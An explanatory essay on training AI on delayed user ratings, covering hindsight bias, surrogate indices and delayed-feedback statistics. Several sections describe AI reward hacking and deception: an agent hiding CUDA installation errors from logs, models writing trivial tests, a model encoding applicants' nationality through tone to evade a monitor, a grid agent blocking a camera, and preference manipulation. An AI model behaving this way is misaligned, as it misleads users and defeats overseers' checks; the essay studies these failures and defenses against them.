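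Asking for a rating both before and after revealing the outcome preserves one judgment that the outcome could not affect. People's memory of their earlier judgment can't replace this record. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. But the early rating doesn't correct the later one, and the difference between them reflects both bias and learning, as it did when trust fell in the BITE study. The early rating may also act as an anchor. This would weaken outcome bias, as it seems to have done for Baron and Hershey's students, but could also stop people from lowering a rating for good reason.

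Showing raters several possible outcomes may reduce hindsight bias, though the evidence is indirect. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, found that people considered the results of scientific experiments less surprising once they had seen them. When the researchers asked people to explain how the opposite result could have happened, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Chen and colleagues confirmed the basic effect with 608 people (0.40 standard deviations). For a chatbot, a developer could show raters that 60 of 100 simulated buyers were satisfied instead of telling them about one buyer. Raters would then have no single result to fix on, but any error in the simulator's odds would affect their ratings.

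Evidence is mixed on whether telling raters what the adviser could have known reduces outcome bias. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 29 students read that the doctor had no more relevant information than they did. Even after the researchers excluded ratings from students who thought outcomes should count, decisions with good results scored 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30. But Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. Listing the information the chatbot had at the top of the rating form takes little effort and may help, but it is unlikely to be enough.

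Asking separately about the advice and the result has the least evidence behind it. It lets unlucky users record their disappointment with the result, which might keep it out of their score for the advice. But Baron and Hershey asked specifically about the quality of thinking and still found the bias, and none of these experiments compared asking one question with asking two. A developer could test the idea by telling all raters the true odds that some advice would work, then showing a random half a success and the others a failure. Some raters in each half would answer one question and the rest would answer two. If the second question helps, the gap in advice scores between the two halves should be smaller among raters who answered both questions.

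The surest way to keep an outcome from affecting a judgment of the advice is to ask someone who does not know the outcome. The user can report what happened, while a second rater sees only the chat and the information the chatbot had. For example, if a shop's chatbot promises that a television has 8K resolution when the shop's data lists no resolution, the second rater can mark the promise down even if the television turns out to be 8K.

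## What an AI learns to do when later approval is the reward

Luck and hindsight bias distort late ratings whether or not anyone trains on them. If a developer uses the ratings as a reward, the AI also becomes more likely to do whatever raises them. It can raise them by giving better advice, but also by affecting which consequences the rater sees, changing what the person wants, or carrying out a long plan that its overseers do not understand.

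### Consequences that never reach the rater

A rater can penalize a false claim in hindsight only if they have seen evidence that it was false. If a chatbot misleads a shopper about a television's resolution, the shopper can read the true figure on the box. But if an AI agent also installed the television and reported that everything was fine, the shopper might know only what was in the report.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what happened. In their model, an evaluator sees some observations o, such as a log file, and considers which courses of events could have produced them. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) the probability that the evaluator gives to it after seeing o. The evaluator's estimate is then

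apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over all possible courses of events. RLHF on such judgments favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log, and the agent can run the CUDA installation with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another r points. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

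Suppose r is 5, the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 5 = −9, but the evaluator values the log at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1. A failure visible in the log is worth −4, and the evaluator values it at −4.

| What the agent does | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
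| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −1 |
| Also tries CUDA, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Also tries CUDA, with errors hidden | 1 | 5 |

Training on these judgments would teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the evaluator rates the agent higher than an optimal agent and overestimates its performance by more.

The agent gains from hiding errors only if the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here, so a more suspicious evaluator can prevent this. But suspicion can also distort training. If CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing successfully, stopping after the drivers is best, because an open attempt has an average value of 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1. But an evaluator who is 60% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure values stopping at 0.6 × (−9) + 0.4 × 1 = −5. The agent therefore learns to make the open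 attempt, which does more harm but leaves a clear record. This is overjustification, or doing worse work to avoid looking bad. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

They prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is worse than the best behaviour but looks better than it. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The result applies to DPO as well as to RLHF with a reward model.

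RLHF may work better if the training algorithm accounts for what evaluators cannot see. In four tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version adjusted in this way learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. To use the adjusted version, a developer would have to estimate what evaluators believe when they see each log. Even an accurate estimate may not be enough. A successful CUDA installation, for example, produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, so the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings which of the two the evaluator would prefer.

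These are small worked examples with idealised evaluators who calculate averages. The model also leaves out the more direct danger that the AI itself might misreport to people how things turned out. For example, an AI that manages someone's savings could say that they are growing when they are not.

Delaying a rating helps only if the user gains evidence that the AI does not control. A log that the AI controls is just as incomplete after a month, but by then the user may have tried to run a program that needs CUDA and seen whether it works. The independent simulator in RLHS provides this kind of evidence without the wait.

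### Preferences that change before the rating

Complete evidence does not solve the problem if the AI has changed what the person wants. Suppose a chatbot persuades the shopper that resolution doesn't matter. The shopper later reads "4K" on the box, doesn't mind, and gives the advice a 5. This shopper knows the facts, unlike the Claude users who kept false beliefs.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function, but this model has a separate one for each state of mind θ the person can be in. The state of mind includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgments. At each step, the AI's action can change both θ and the outside situation, so the same action can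 get a low score from the person today and a high one next month.

The smallest useful case has two actions and two sets of preferences. An AI can influence the person or leave them alone.

| | Score by the first preferences | Score by the later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the person | −1 | +1 |
| Leave the person alone | 0 | 0 |

If the AI influences the person, they end up with the later preferences and give a final rating of +1; otherwise they keep the first preferences and give a 0. Training on final ratings therefore favours influencing the person, even though they objected to it beforehand. Scoring both actions by the first preferences would favour leaving the person alone.

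Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rather not see them and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system trained on the sum of the ratings he gives at the time learns to convert him if it has at least three steps, because two such recommendations total 0 and three total +100. With his final ratings as the reward, one step is enough, because the converted Bob also approves of the recommendation that converted him.

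If people's preferences change, a developer has to decide which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | What it scores by | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preferences held at each moment | An early change can pay off through higher scores later |
| Final reward | The preferences held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
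| Initial reward | The preferences held at the start | The person cannot outgrow them |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person develop beyond them, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, but the AI must not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
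| Myopic reward | Current preferences, for the next step only | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may judge the result worse than the AI doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only action allowed |

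The last objective also rules out a behaviour if another permitted behaviour is better by some of these preferences and at least as good by all the rest. In the two-action example, the objective forbids influence because influence scores below 0 under the first preferences.

The argument for final reward, like the usual argument for late ratings, is that people often understand what they want better after experience. But Carroll and colleagues say that final reward gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They see ordinary RLHF as similar, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected them. If the rating comes a month later, an AI in regular contact with the person has many more chances to influence them first.

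Relying on a person's initial preferences also causes problems. Suppose a developer trains a therapy chatbot on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an AI serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there even though he hates it once he has started.

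These are invented cases with chosen numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. In the model, people's reward functions are also known, while a real developer would have to infer them from ratings.

Asking for approval later can strengthen or weaken an AI's incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of training an AI on results over a longer period. It makes slower kinds of influence possible, such as gradually changing someone's tastes. It also gives the AI longer to benefit from a change, so influence that loses 50 points at first and then gains one extra point a day raises the total only after more than 50 days. But a longer period can also reveal harm. Clickbait gets clicks today but reduces readers' trust in a website, so a system trained on the next click learns to recommend it, while one trained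 on months of use can learn to avoid it. Late feedback helps here because the readers notice the harm and still mind it.

### Whether later gladness shows that a choice was right

You can't tell from the two-action table whether the influence was bad. The same numbers would describe a piano teacher whose pupil hates practising at 8 and is glad of it at 18. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their model can also seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story. Training on later approval would be safe if approval always showed that a choice was right, but approval can also result from bad influence.

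The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that being glad about a choice later does not by itself show that the choice was right. People often decide what to do by asking what they will be glad about. Someone choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, for example, may sensibly decide to work because they will be glad tomorrow if they do and sorry if they don't.

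The same reasoning can go wrong when a choice shapes what people come to love. Suppose the parents of a deaf baby can choose a treatment that would let the child hear. If they decline, deafness will help form the child's friendships and character, and the parents will love the person the child becomes and be glad they declined. Harman accepts that this gladness can be entirely reasonable, but denies that it shows they should decline. It comes from their attachment to the child they have, not from discovering that declining was better. If they had chosen the treatment, they would have loved the child who grew up hearing and been glad of that choice instead.

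Advice from an AI can have the same effect. A user might quit a secure job on a chatbot's advice, move to another city and meet a partner there. Five years later, the user may reasonably be glad about the move and rate the advice a 5, even if the chatbot knew nothing about the city and most people in the same position would have been worse off. The user has the facts right and has forgotten nothing, but the rating reflects attachment to the life that followed, so it is weak evidence of whether the chatbot should give such advice again.

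A defender of late ratings can reply that people's future concerns matter to what they should do now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses Parfit's objection that theories which base reasons on desires cannot explain this. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right about our intuitions, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority when we deliberate now. A 20-year-old who doesn't care about old age still seems to have some reason to save for it. If later endorsement never counted, teachers and therapists could not justify helping people to want better things.

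One way to keep the sensible part of the reasoning is to consider the person's attitude in each possible future. The writer with the paper would be glad to have worked and would regret watching the film, so the writer would favour working in either future. The parents would be glad whichever choice they made, so their gladness gives no reason to prefer either. In the two-action example, the person would prefer whichever action was taken, whether that was being influenced or being left alone, so the pref­erence differs between the two futures.

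A late rating comes from only one of these futures. To learn something about the other, a developer could give the advice to a random half of users and later ask both halves which course they prefer. If people who did not get the advice also wish they had, their view cannot come from attachment to a life the advice produced. That result would show more than a high rating from users who followed the advice, but the experiment would not settle what to do when the groups disagree.

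### Long plans and the overseer's forecast

A late rating can also reward a series of actions that look harmless one by one. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software for a month, and the developer rewards it at the end according to how few errors customers reported. In the first week, the agent could move the error-report form to a page that hardly anyone visits. When the reward arrives three weeks later, ordinary reinforcement learning gives that earlier step credit for it.

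An alternative is to reward each action according to how good an overseer expects its consequences to be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a reward of this kind for decisions with very long-term effects, where a developer can't wait 40 years for each result to train an AI. The overseer could also see an action's short-term consequences and use them to predict the later ones. Christiano acknowledged the drawback that the AI's competence about the long term then depends on the overseer's.

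Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the discounted sum of present and future rewards, so an action can earn credit for rewards that arrive much later. MONA chooses the action at step t to maximise

rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ)

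where rₜ is the reward for that step alone and A is the overseer's forecast of how useful action aₜ will be in situation sₜ. If the forecast is good, the AI can still learn to take a step that pays off later, but only if the overseer can see beforehand why the step is useful. In the software example, moving the form would earn nothing extra unless the overseer thought it was a good idea.

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step if it needs at least two actions that would not achieve it separately. Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which such hacks were possible. They compared ordinary training with MONA, using the same rewards for each step and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

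In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. One reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and another on how many of them the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the task. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, so the setting was somewhat artificial.

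In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher, where the correct decision was to accept, it wrote approvingly of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, where the correct decision was to reject, it wrote that the same income left very little to spare. The model trained with MONA made decisions that were about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect them.

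The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in one box, which the camera then sees, ending the game. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With a perfect forecast, the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

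### What MONA costs

By design, MONA gives up some measured reward. An AI trained this way learns neither harmful nor excellent plans that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who forecast the move's value would have rated it low. In Go this would be a pure loss, because it is always clear who won. In the programming environment, losing the reward was a good thing, because it came from trivial tests. In early 2025, the researchers thought that developers did not yet need MONA for most systems, and recommended better monitoring first.

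How well the agent does the task also depends on the quality of the forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecast in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to count rewards from more of the following steps to solve the task, but counting too many led it to block the camera again. Even with large errors, they could find a middle setting where the agent did the task well without blocking the camera, but they could recognise that setting only because they already knew what the hack looked like.

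A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), shows how much worse an agent can perform when the forecast of approval is learned. It confirms from the published data that agents with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and agents with a perfect forecast in none. It then replaces the perfect forecast with models trained to predict approval. The best of these also produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the perfect forecast. It avoided hacking mainly because it rarely achieved anything. These were small pilot runs, so more training might close much of the gap, but chatbot developers have no perfect forecast to start from.

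### Letting outcomes back into the forecast

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecast by showing it what happens next. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. Because the copy never changed, the model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour. It learned to influence the copy instead, again through the tone of the text, and nationality affected the decisions once more.

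They present this as a specific way hindsight feedback such as RLHS can fail. The comparison is only partly fair to RLHS, because the fixed copy read the text the model wrote, whereas the simulator in the television shop did not read the chat. The criticism applies fully where a simulator has to read the output, as it would for a cover letter.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. As approval depends more on the actual results of the AI's actions, the AI can find more reward, but the overseer can be less certain how the AI got it.

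| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The AI is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the AI continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack will produce it |
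| Finishes the task personally in a simulation | The AI's action may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation | The AI can exploit anything that the simulation includes |
| Waits for the real result | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

An immediate rating by a careful reader resembles the second row. A rating made after real consequences resembles the last row, if the developer credits it to all the actions that led to those consequences. A rating based on simulated hindsight falls between the two.

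Even a pure forecast is partly based on outcomes, because the overseer judges an action by how similar ones turned out before. If some of those results only looked good because the AI had hidden a failure, the overseer will now approve of the kind of action that hid it.

### When forecasts are safer and when outcomes are

When an overseer rates an action by forecasting its results, an AI can gain by making the overseer think the action will turn out well. Hindsight ratings were meant to correct this weakness. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not remove it, although MONA does remove the reward for setting up later steps. They also say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, because a flattering answer takes only one step. The false assurances that earned high ratings in the television shop also took only one step, so MONA would not fix those either.

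Suppose a candid answer is worth 5 points to a user and a misleading one 3. A reward based on forecasts is higher for the misleading answer if its wording makes the overseer overestimate its value by more than 2 points. A reward based on outcomes is higher for the misleading answer if the AI inflates the later rating by more than 2 points, whether by hiding consequences or by changing what the user wants. Whichever reward the AI can inflate less is therefore safer.

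Rewarding outcomes is usually safer when the exchange is short, the result arrives soon, and the rater can check it without the AI's help. The shopper's television purchase meets all three conditions. The chatbot can easily make the shopper expect too high a resolution, but it can't control what is printed on the box and has little time to change what the shopper wants from a television. The same holds for a program if somebody else writes the tests. In the programming environment, the measured outcome was misleading because the model had written the tests itself.

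Forecasts are usually safer when an AI acts over many steps, can alter the record of what it did, or stays in contact with the person who will rate it. An engineer who reviews each change to a company's software can ask why the error-report form has to move, while a manager who sees only next month's count of complaints has no reason to ask. Someone who has not spent a year talking with a companion chatbot may judge its messages better than the user does, because the chatbot has not shaped that person's wishes. Forecasts work only if the overseer can understand each step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

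A blog post about the method, also called *MONA*, argues that hacks confined to one step are less dangerous because a single action has limited effects and is more likely to be useless than harmful. This is plausible for an agent that takes thousands of small steps, but less convincing for advice, since one persuasive answer can lead somebody to sell a house.

An AI that manages a client's savings can create both dangers at once. The client cannot judge the trades beforehand, so the AI can easily sway the client's forecasts. If the AI also writes the quarterly statements, it can easily make the client satisfied later without earning any profit. Changing when the client gives the rating would not help much. The client would be better protected if the bank sent the statements directly and a second adviser, who had not read the AI's arguments, reviewed the larger trades before they went through.

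## Combining early and late ratings in one training signal

A developer who collects both early and late ratings can combine them. Early ratings are plentiful but easy to inflate, while late ones arrive slowly and come from a few users who may not be typical. Survey statisticians, advertisers and streaming services have the same problem with other kinds of late data, and chatbot developers can adapt their methods.

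### Predicting the late rating and correcting the prediction

Let I be the early rating of a chat and D the late one. The developer first uses older data to build a rule f that predicts D from I. The rule then supplies predictions for the many chats that have only an early rating, and a smaller sample with both ratings shows how wrong the predictions are:

estimated mean of D = mean of f(I) over the early-only chats + mean of (D − f(I)) over the followed-up chats

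The simplest rule predicts that the late rating will equal the early one. Suppose early ratings average 4.2 over 10,000 chats. In a separate sample of 400 followed-up chats, the early ratings average 4.1 and the late ones 3.4, so the rule's predictions are 0.7 too high on average. The estimated average late rating is therefore 4.2 − 0.7 = 3.5. The late ratings alone would give 3.4, but the followed-up users also gave slightly lower early ratings than the others, and the formula adjusts for that.

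Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend this idea to many kinds of estimate. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. It is right on average even if f predicts badly, because any error that f adds to the first term disappears again in the second. A bad rule costs only precision. With N early-only chats and n followed-up chats, the standard error is

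√(Var(D − f(I)) / n + Var(f(I)) / N)

The table applies this to 10,000 chats with only early ratings and 400 that were followed up. It assumes that late ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 and that f is the best straight-line prediction.

| Correlation between early and late ratings | Standard error | Late ratings needed for the same precision without early ones |
|---|---|---|
| Early ratings not used | 0.070 | 400 |
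| 0.3 | 0.067 | about 440 |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | about 1,040 |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten thousand early ratings are worth only about 40 extra late ones. Collecting more early ratings would hardly help, because almost all the remaining error comes from the 400 follow-ups.

A poor rule can make the estimate less precise than the late ratings alone. If the correlation is 0.3 and the developer uses the raw early rating as the prediction, the standard error rises to 0.084 (assuming early ratings vary as much as late ones). *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the predictions in both terms by a weight λ chosen from the data. The estimate uses only the late ratings when λ is 0 and matches the original formula when λ is 1. Here the best weight is about 0.29, which brings the error back to 0.067. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same weighted formula to reduce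 human annotation, and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

The developer must not count predictions as real late ratings, because this understates the standard error. Treating all 10,400 ratings as real would give a standard error of about 0.014, a fifth of the true value when the correlation is 0.3. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this mistake leads researchers to collect too few real labels.

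The guarantee also requires the followed-up chats to come from the same population as the rest, so the developer has to either follow up persistently on a random sample or weight replies by the inverse of their response rates.

The formula produces one average for a model, which is enough to choose between two versions, but training needs a score for each answer. A developer could use f as the reward, perhaps with the answer's text as an added input. Subtracting 0.7 from every score would change nothing, because training depends on the differences between answers' scores. The correction therefore has to differ between kinds of answers, such as confident and cautious ones, so each kind needs its own follow-ups.

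### A health coach evaluated from its logs

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied a formula of this form to a working chatbot. Seven students uploaded data from Apple's Health app and talked with a coach that could run code, search the web and send emails. They rated 280 of its 350 replies from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers wanted to estimate how other versions of the coach would have done, such as one that always used a tool, without a new trial. For user satisfaction, they averaged this quantity over all 350 replies:

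q(new version) + (m / p) × w × (r − q(actual reply))

Here q is the predicted rating and r is the real one. m is 1 if the student rated the reply and 0 if not, and p is the estimated probability of a rating. The weight w is how much more likely the new version would have been than the real coach to do what the real coach did. As before, the formula starts with a prediction and adds a correction from the cases with real ratings. The researchers could partly predict which replies had ratings, so the rated replies were not a random sample. Dividing by p adjusts for this.

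The version that always used a tool got the highest total score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for a version that never did. But the total depends on how the researchers weighted satisfaction, tool success and a measure of engagement. The version without tools scored higher on satisfaction and on an unweighted sum of the other two. The plausible ranges for the totals also overlapped.

The average also hid large differences between users. Constant tool use lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations among students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but raised it by 0.53 among those with high literacy and low confidence. These figures describe very few people, with seven students in four such groups, but they show why a developer should check a combined score separately for different users.

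All the ratings were immediate, so the study shows how to correct for missing ratings but not for opinions that change. Students had already shared data on their sleep and activity, so a longer study could compare their ratings with later changes in both.

### When silence means "not yet"

An online advertiser wants to know which ads lead to purchases, but a purchase can happen as late as a month after the click. If the advertiser counts everyone who has not bought yet as a "no", recent ads look much worse than they are. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, treats a missing purchase as stronger evidence of a "no" the more time has passed since the click.

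The method combines a model of whether the event will ever happen with a model of how long it takes. Let p be the probability that it happens eventually and k the rate at which it arrives, so that the average delay is 1/k. The probability of having seen nothing after e days is then

(1 − p) + p × exp(−k × e)

The first part covers people for whom the event will never happen, and the second covers those for whom it hasn't happened yet. If the event happens after d days, its contribution is p × k × exp(−k × d). Training chooses p and k to make the observed events and silences as probable as possible, and both can vary with the features of each case. The developer then keeps the model of p and discards the model of the delay.

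Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends televisions, and 30% of buyers eventually return the set, after an average of ten days. A buyer who still has the set after two days has a 26% chance of returning it later. That chance falls to 14% after ten days and 2% after thirty. A developer who looked only at two-day-old purchases and counted every buyer who hadn't returned the set as satisfied would see a return rate of about 5%.

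The exponential formula assumes that a return that has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive on any day. That assumption would not fit an error that customers discover when their next monthly bill arrives. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, mention a later method that learns the pattern of delays from data instead.

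Surveys pose a harder problem because a disappointed user may never answer. Delayed-label models therefore suit events that the developer can record without the user's help, such as returned products, reopened support requests or deleted code.

Ktena and colleagues tested related methods at Twitter, where even a five-minute delay in updating the advertising model could be very damaging. Each ad entered the training data immediately as "not clicked", then again as "clicked" if a click came. If a share p of ads get clicks, the share of "clicked" entries is b = p / (1 + p), so the developer can recover the true share with p = b / (1 − b). For example, 100 ads with 20 clicks produce 120 entries, so b = 20/120 = 1/6 and p = (1/6) / (5/6) = 0.2.

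In a week-long live test, this correction raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% compared with ordinary training on the same stream, and a version that reweighted the entries raised it by 55%. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gain in normal use could differ. The researchers tried Chapelle's method only on stored data, where it beat ordinary training on Twitter's ads but did worse than the two corrections. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that also feeds confirmed "no" cases back into training. Alibaba uses this method in its advertising system, and conversion rates rose by over 6% in several settings. These results show that the corrections work at scale, but clicks and purchases do not measure whether customers were later glad they clicked or bought.

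### Early signals as stand-ins

In medicine, a trial may measure cholesterol instead of waiting to see who develops heart disease. Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate. Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into a surrogate index. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains, it is

E[Y | S, X]

or the average late outcome Y among people in older data who had the same early signals S and the same background X. A developer could randomly assign users to an old or a new chatbot, record their early signals, and compare the average index of the two groups. This would give an estimate of the effect on next month's ratings within days.

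The estimate is correct only if the choice of chatbot affects the late outcome entirely through the early signals. That is, among people with the same S and X, the late outcome must not depend on which chatbot they used. The relationship between early signals and late outcomes must also be the same in the experiment as in the older data.

Suppose that, in the older data, chats with an early rating of 5 had an average late rating of 4.2, and chats with an early rating of 4 had an average of 3.5. The old chatbot gets equal numbers of each, so its late average is 3.85. The new one gets a 5 in 70% of chats and a 4 in the rest, so the index predicts a late average of 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 3.99. But if the extra 5s come from chats with false assurances, which users later rate 2.0 on average, the true late average is 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 3.55. The index predicts a gain of 0.14 when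 the average actually falls by 0.30, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two causes of failure. First, something else may influence both the early and late measurements. Cheerful users, for instance, may give high ratings both times, which makes the early rating look more important than it is. Second, the new chatbot may affect the late outcome in a way that the early signals don't capture. In the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades while students learned less.

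*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time, but named content quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook switched off ranking rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. Making a chatbot more flattering also changes content quality, so the general rule offers little reassurance to developers who rely on short tests.

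The experts also found it hard to beat a very simple surrogate, the same measure taken earlier. To predict ratings after two months, a developer might do better with the same survey after two weeks than with an elaborate model of thumbs ratings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this approach at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time, but the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later data would have supported launching. The 95% probably includes many tests with no clear effect at either time.

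Surrogates can also guide decisions about individual customers. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A rule trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Combining early signals to predict the late outcome can therefore work better than treating an early result as the goal.

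### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify prefers to recommend podcasts that listeners return to, and measures this by how many days they listen in the 60 days after discovering a show. A new show has no such record. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) trained a model on complete 60-day records of older shows to learn how listening in the first days relates to listening later. For a new show, the model predicts the total from the days seen so far, estimates the prediction's uncertainty, and updates both every day. Real data gradually replace the predictions, so the estimate does not have to rely on the early days alone.

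In simulations with Spotify's data, a system that learned only from whether listeners came back on the second day did badly. One that waited for complete records did about as badly for the first 60 days. The progressive method did only slightly worse than an imaginary system that could see all 60 days at once.

Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users, comparing the progressive method with a system that waited for complete records. The progressive method led to over 50% more listening days per displayed recommendation for recent shows, and 7% more across all shows. Users discovered slightly fewer shows per recommendation, so measuring discoveries alone would have slightly favored the comparison system. Spotify later introduced the progressive method for all users.

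A chatbot developer could likewise predict the final outcome from a thumbs rating, then update the prediction when the user rephrases the question, deletes the answer from a document or fills in a survey. The choice of final outcome would still matter, because listening days measure habit, and a chatbot trained to maximise a similar measure, such as return visits, could learn to make people dependent on it.

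### Why training breaks the link

Predictions of late ratings are based on answers that earlier models wrote. Among those answers, a high early rating is partly a sign of quality, because a clear and correct answer tends to please people at once and later. Training then favours anything that raises the prediction, including features that please people only at first. As answers with those features become more common, the earlier relationship between early ratings and quality no longer holds. In the television shop, for instance, immediate ratings no longer correlated significantly with true utility among customers of the chatbot trained on those ratings.

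Sigerson and colleagues give an example of what one expert called "metric gaming". Past experiments may show that users' activity after 7 days predicts their activity after 60. If a team then sends users a notification every 7 days, 7-day activity rises, but for a reason that has little to do with why it used to predict 60-day activity.

Models can also learn to exploit later signals. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains one of its models on whether programmers immediately accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this model handles over 400 million requests a day. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor also measures whether edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-up messages. Training on user feedback increased the persistence of edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied messages by 3.13%.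 But AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) describes how the agent learned to avoid the penalty for unwanted edits by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and adjusted the reward.

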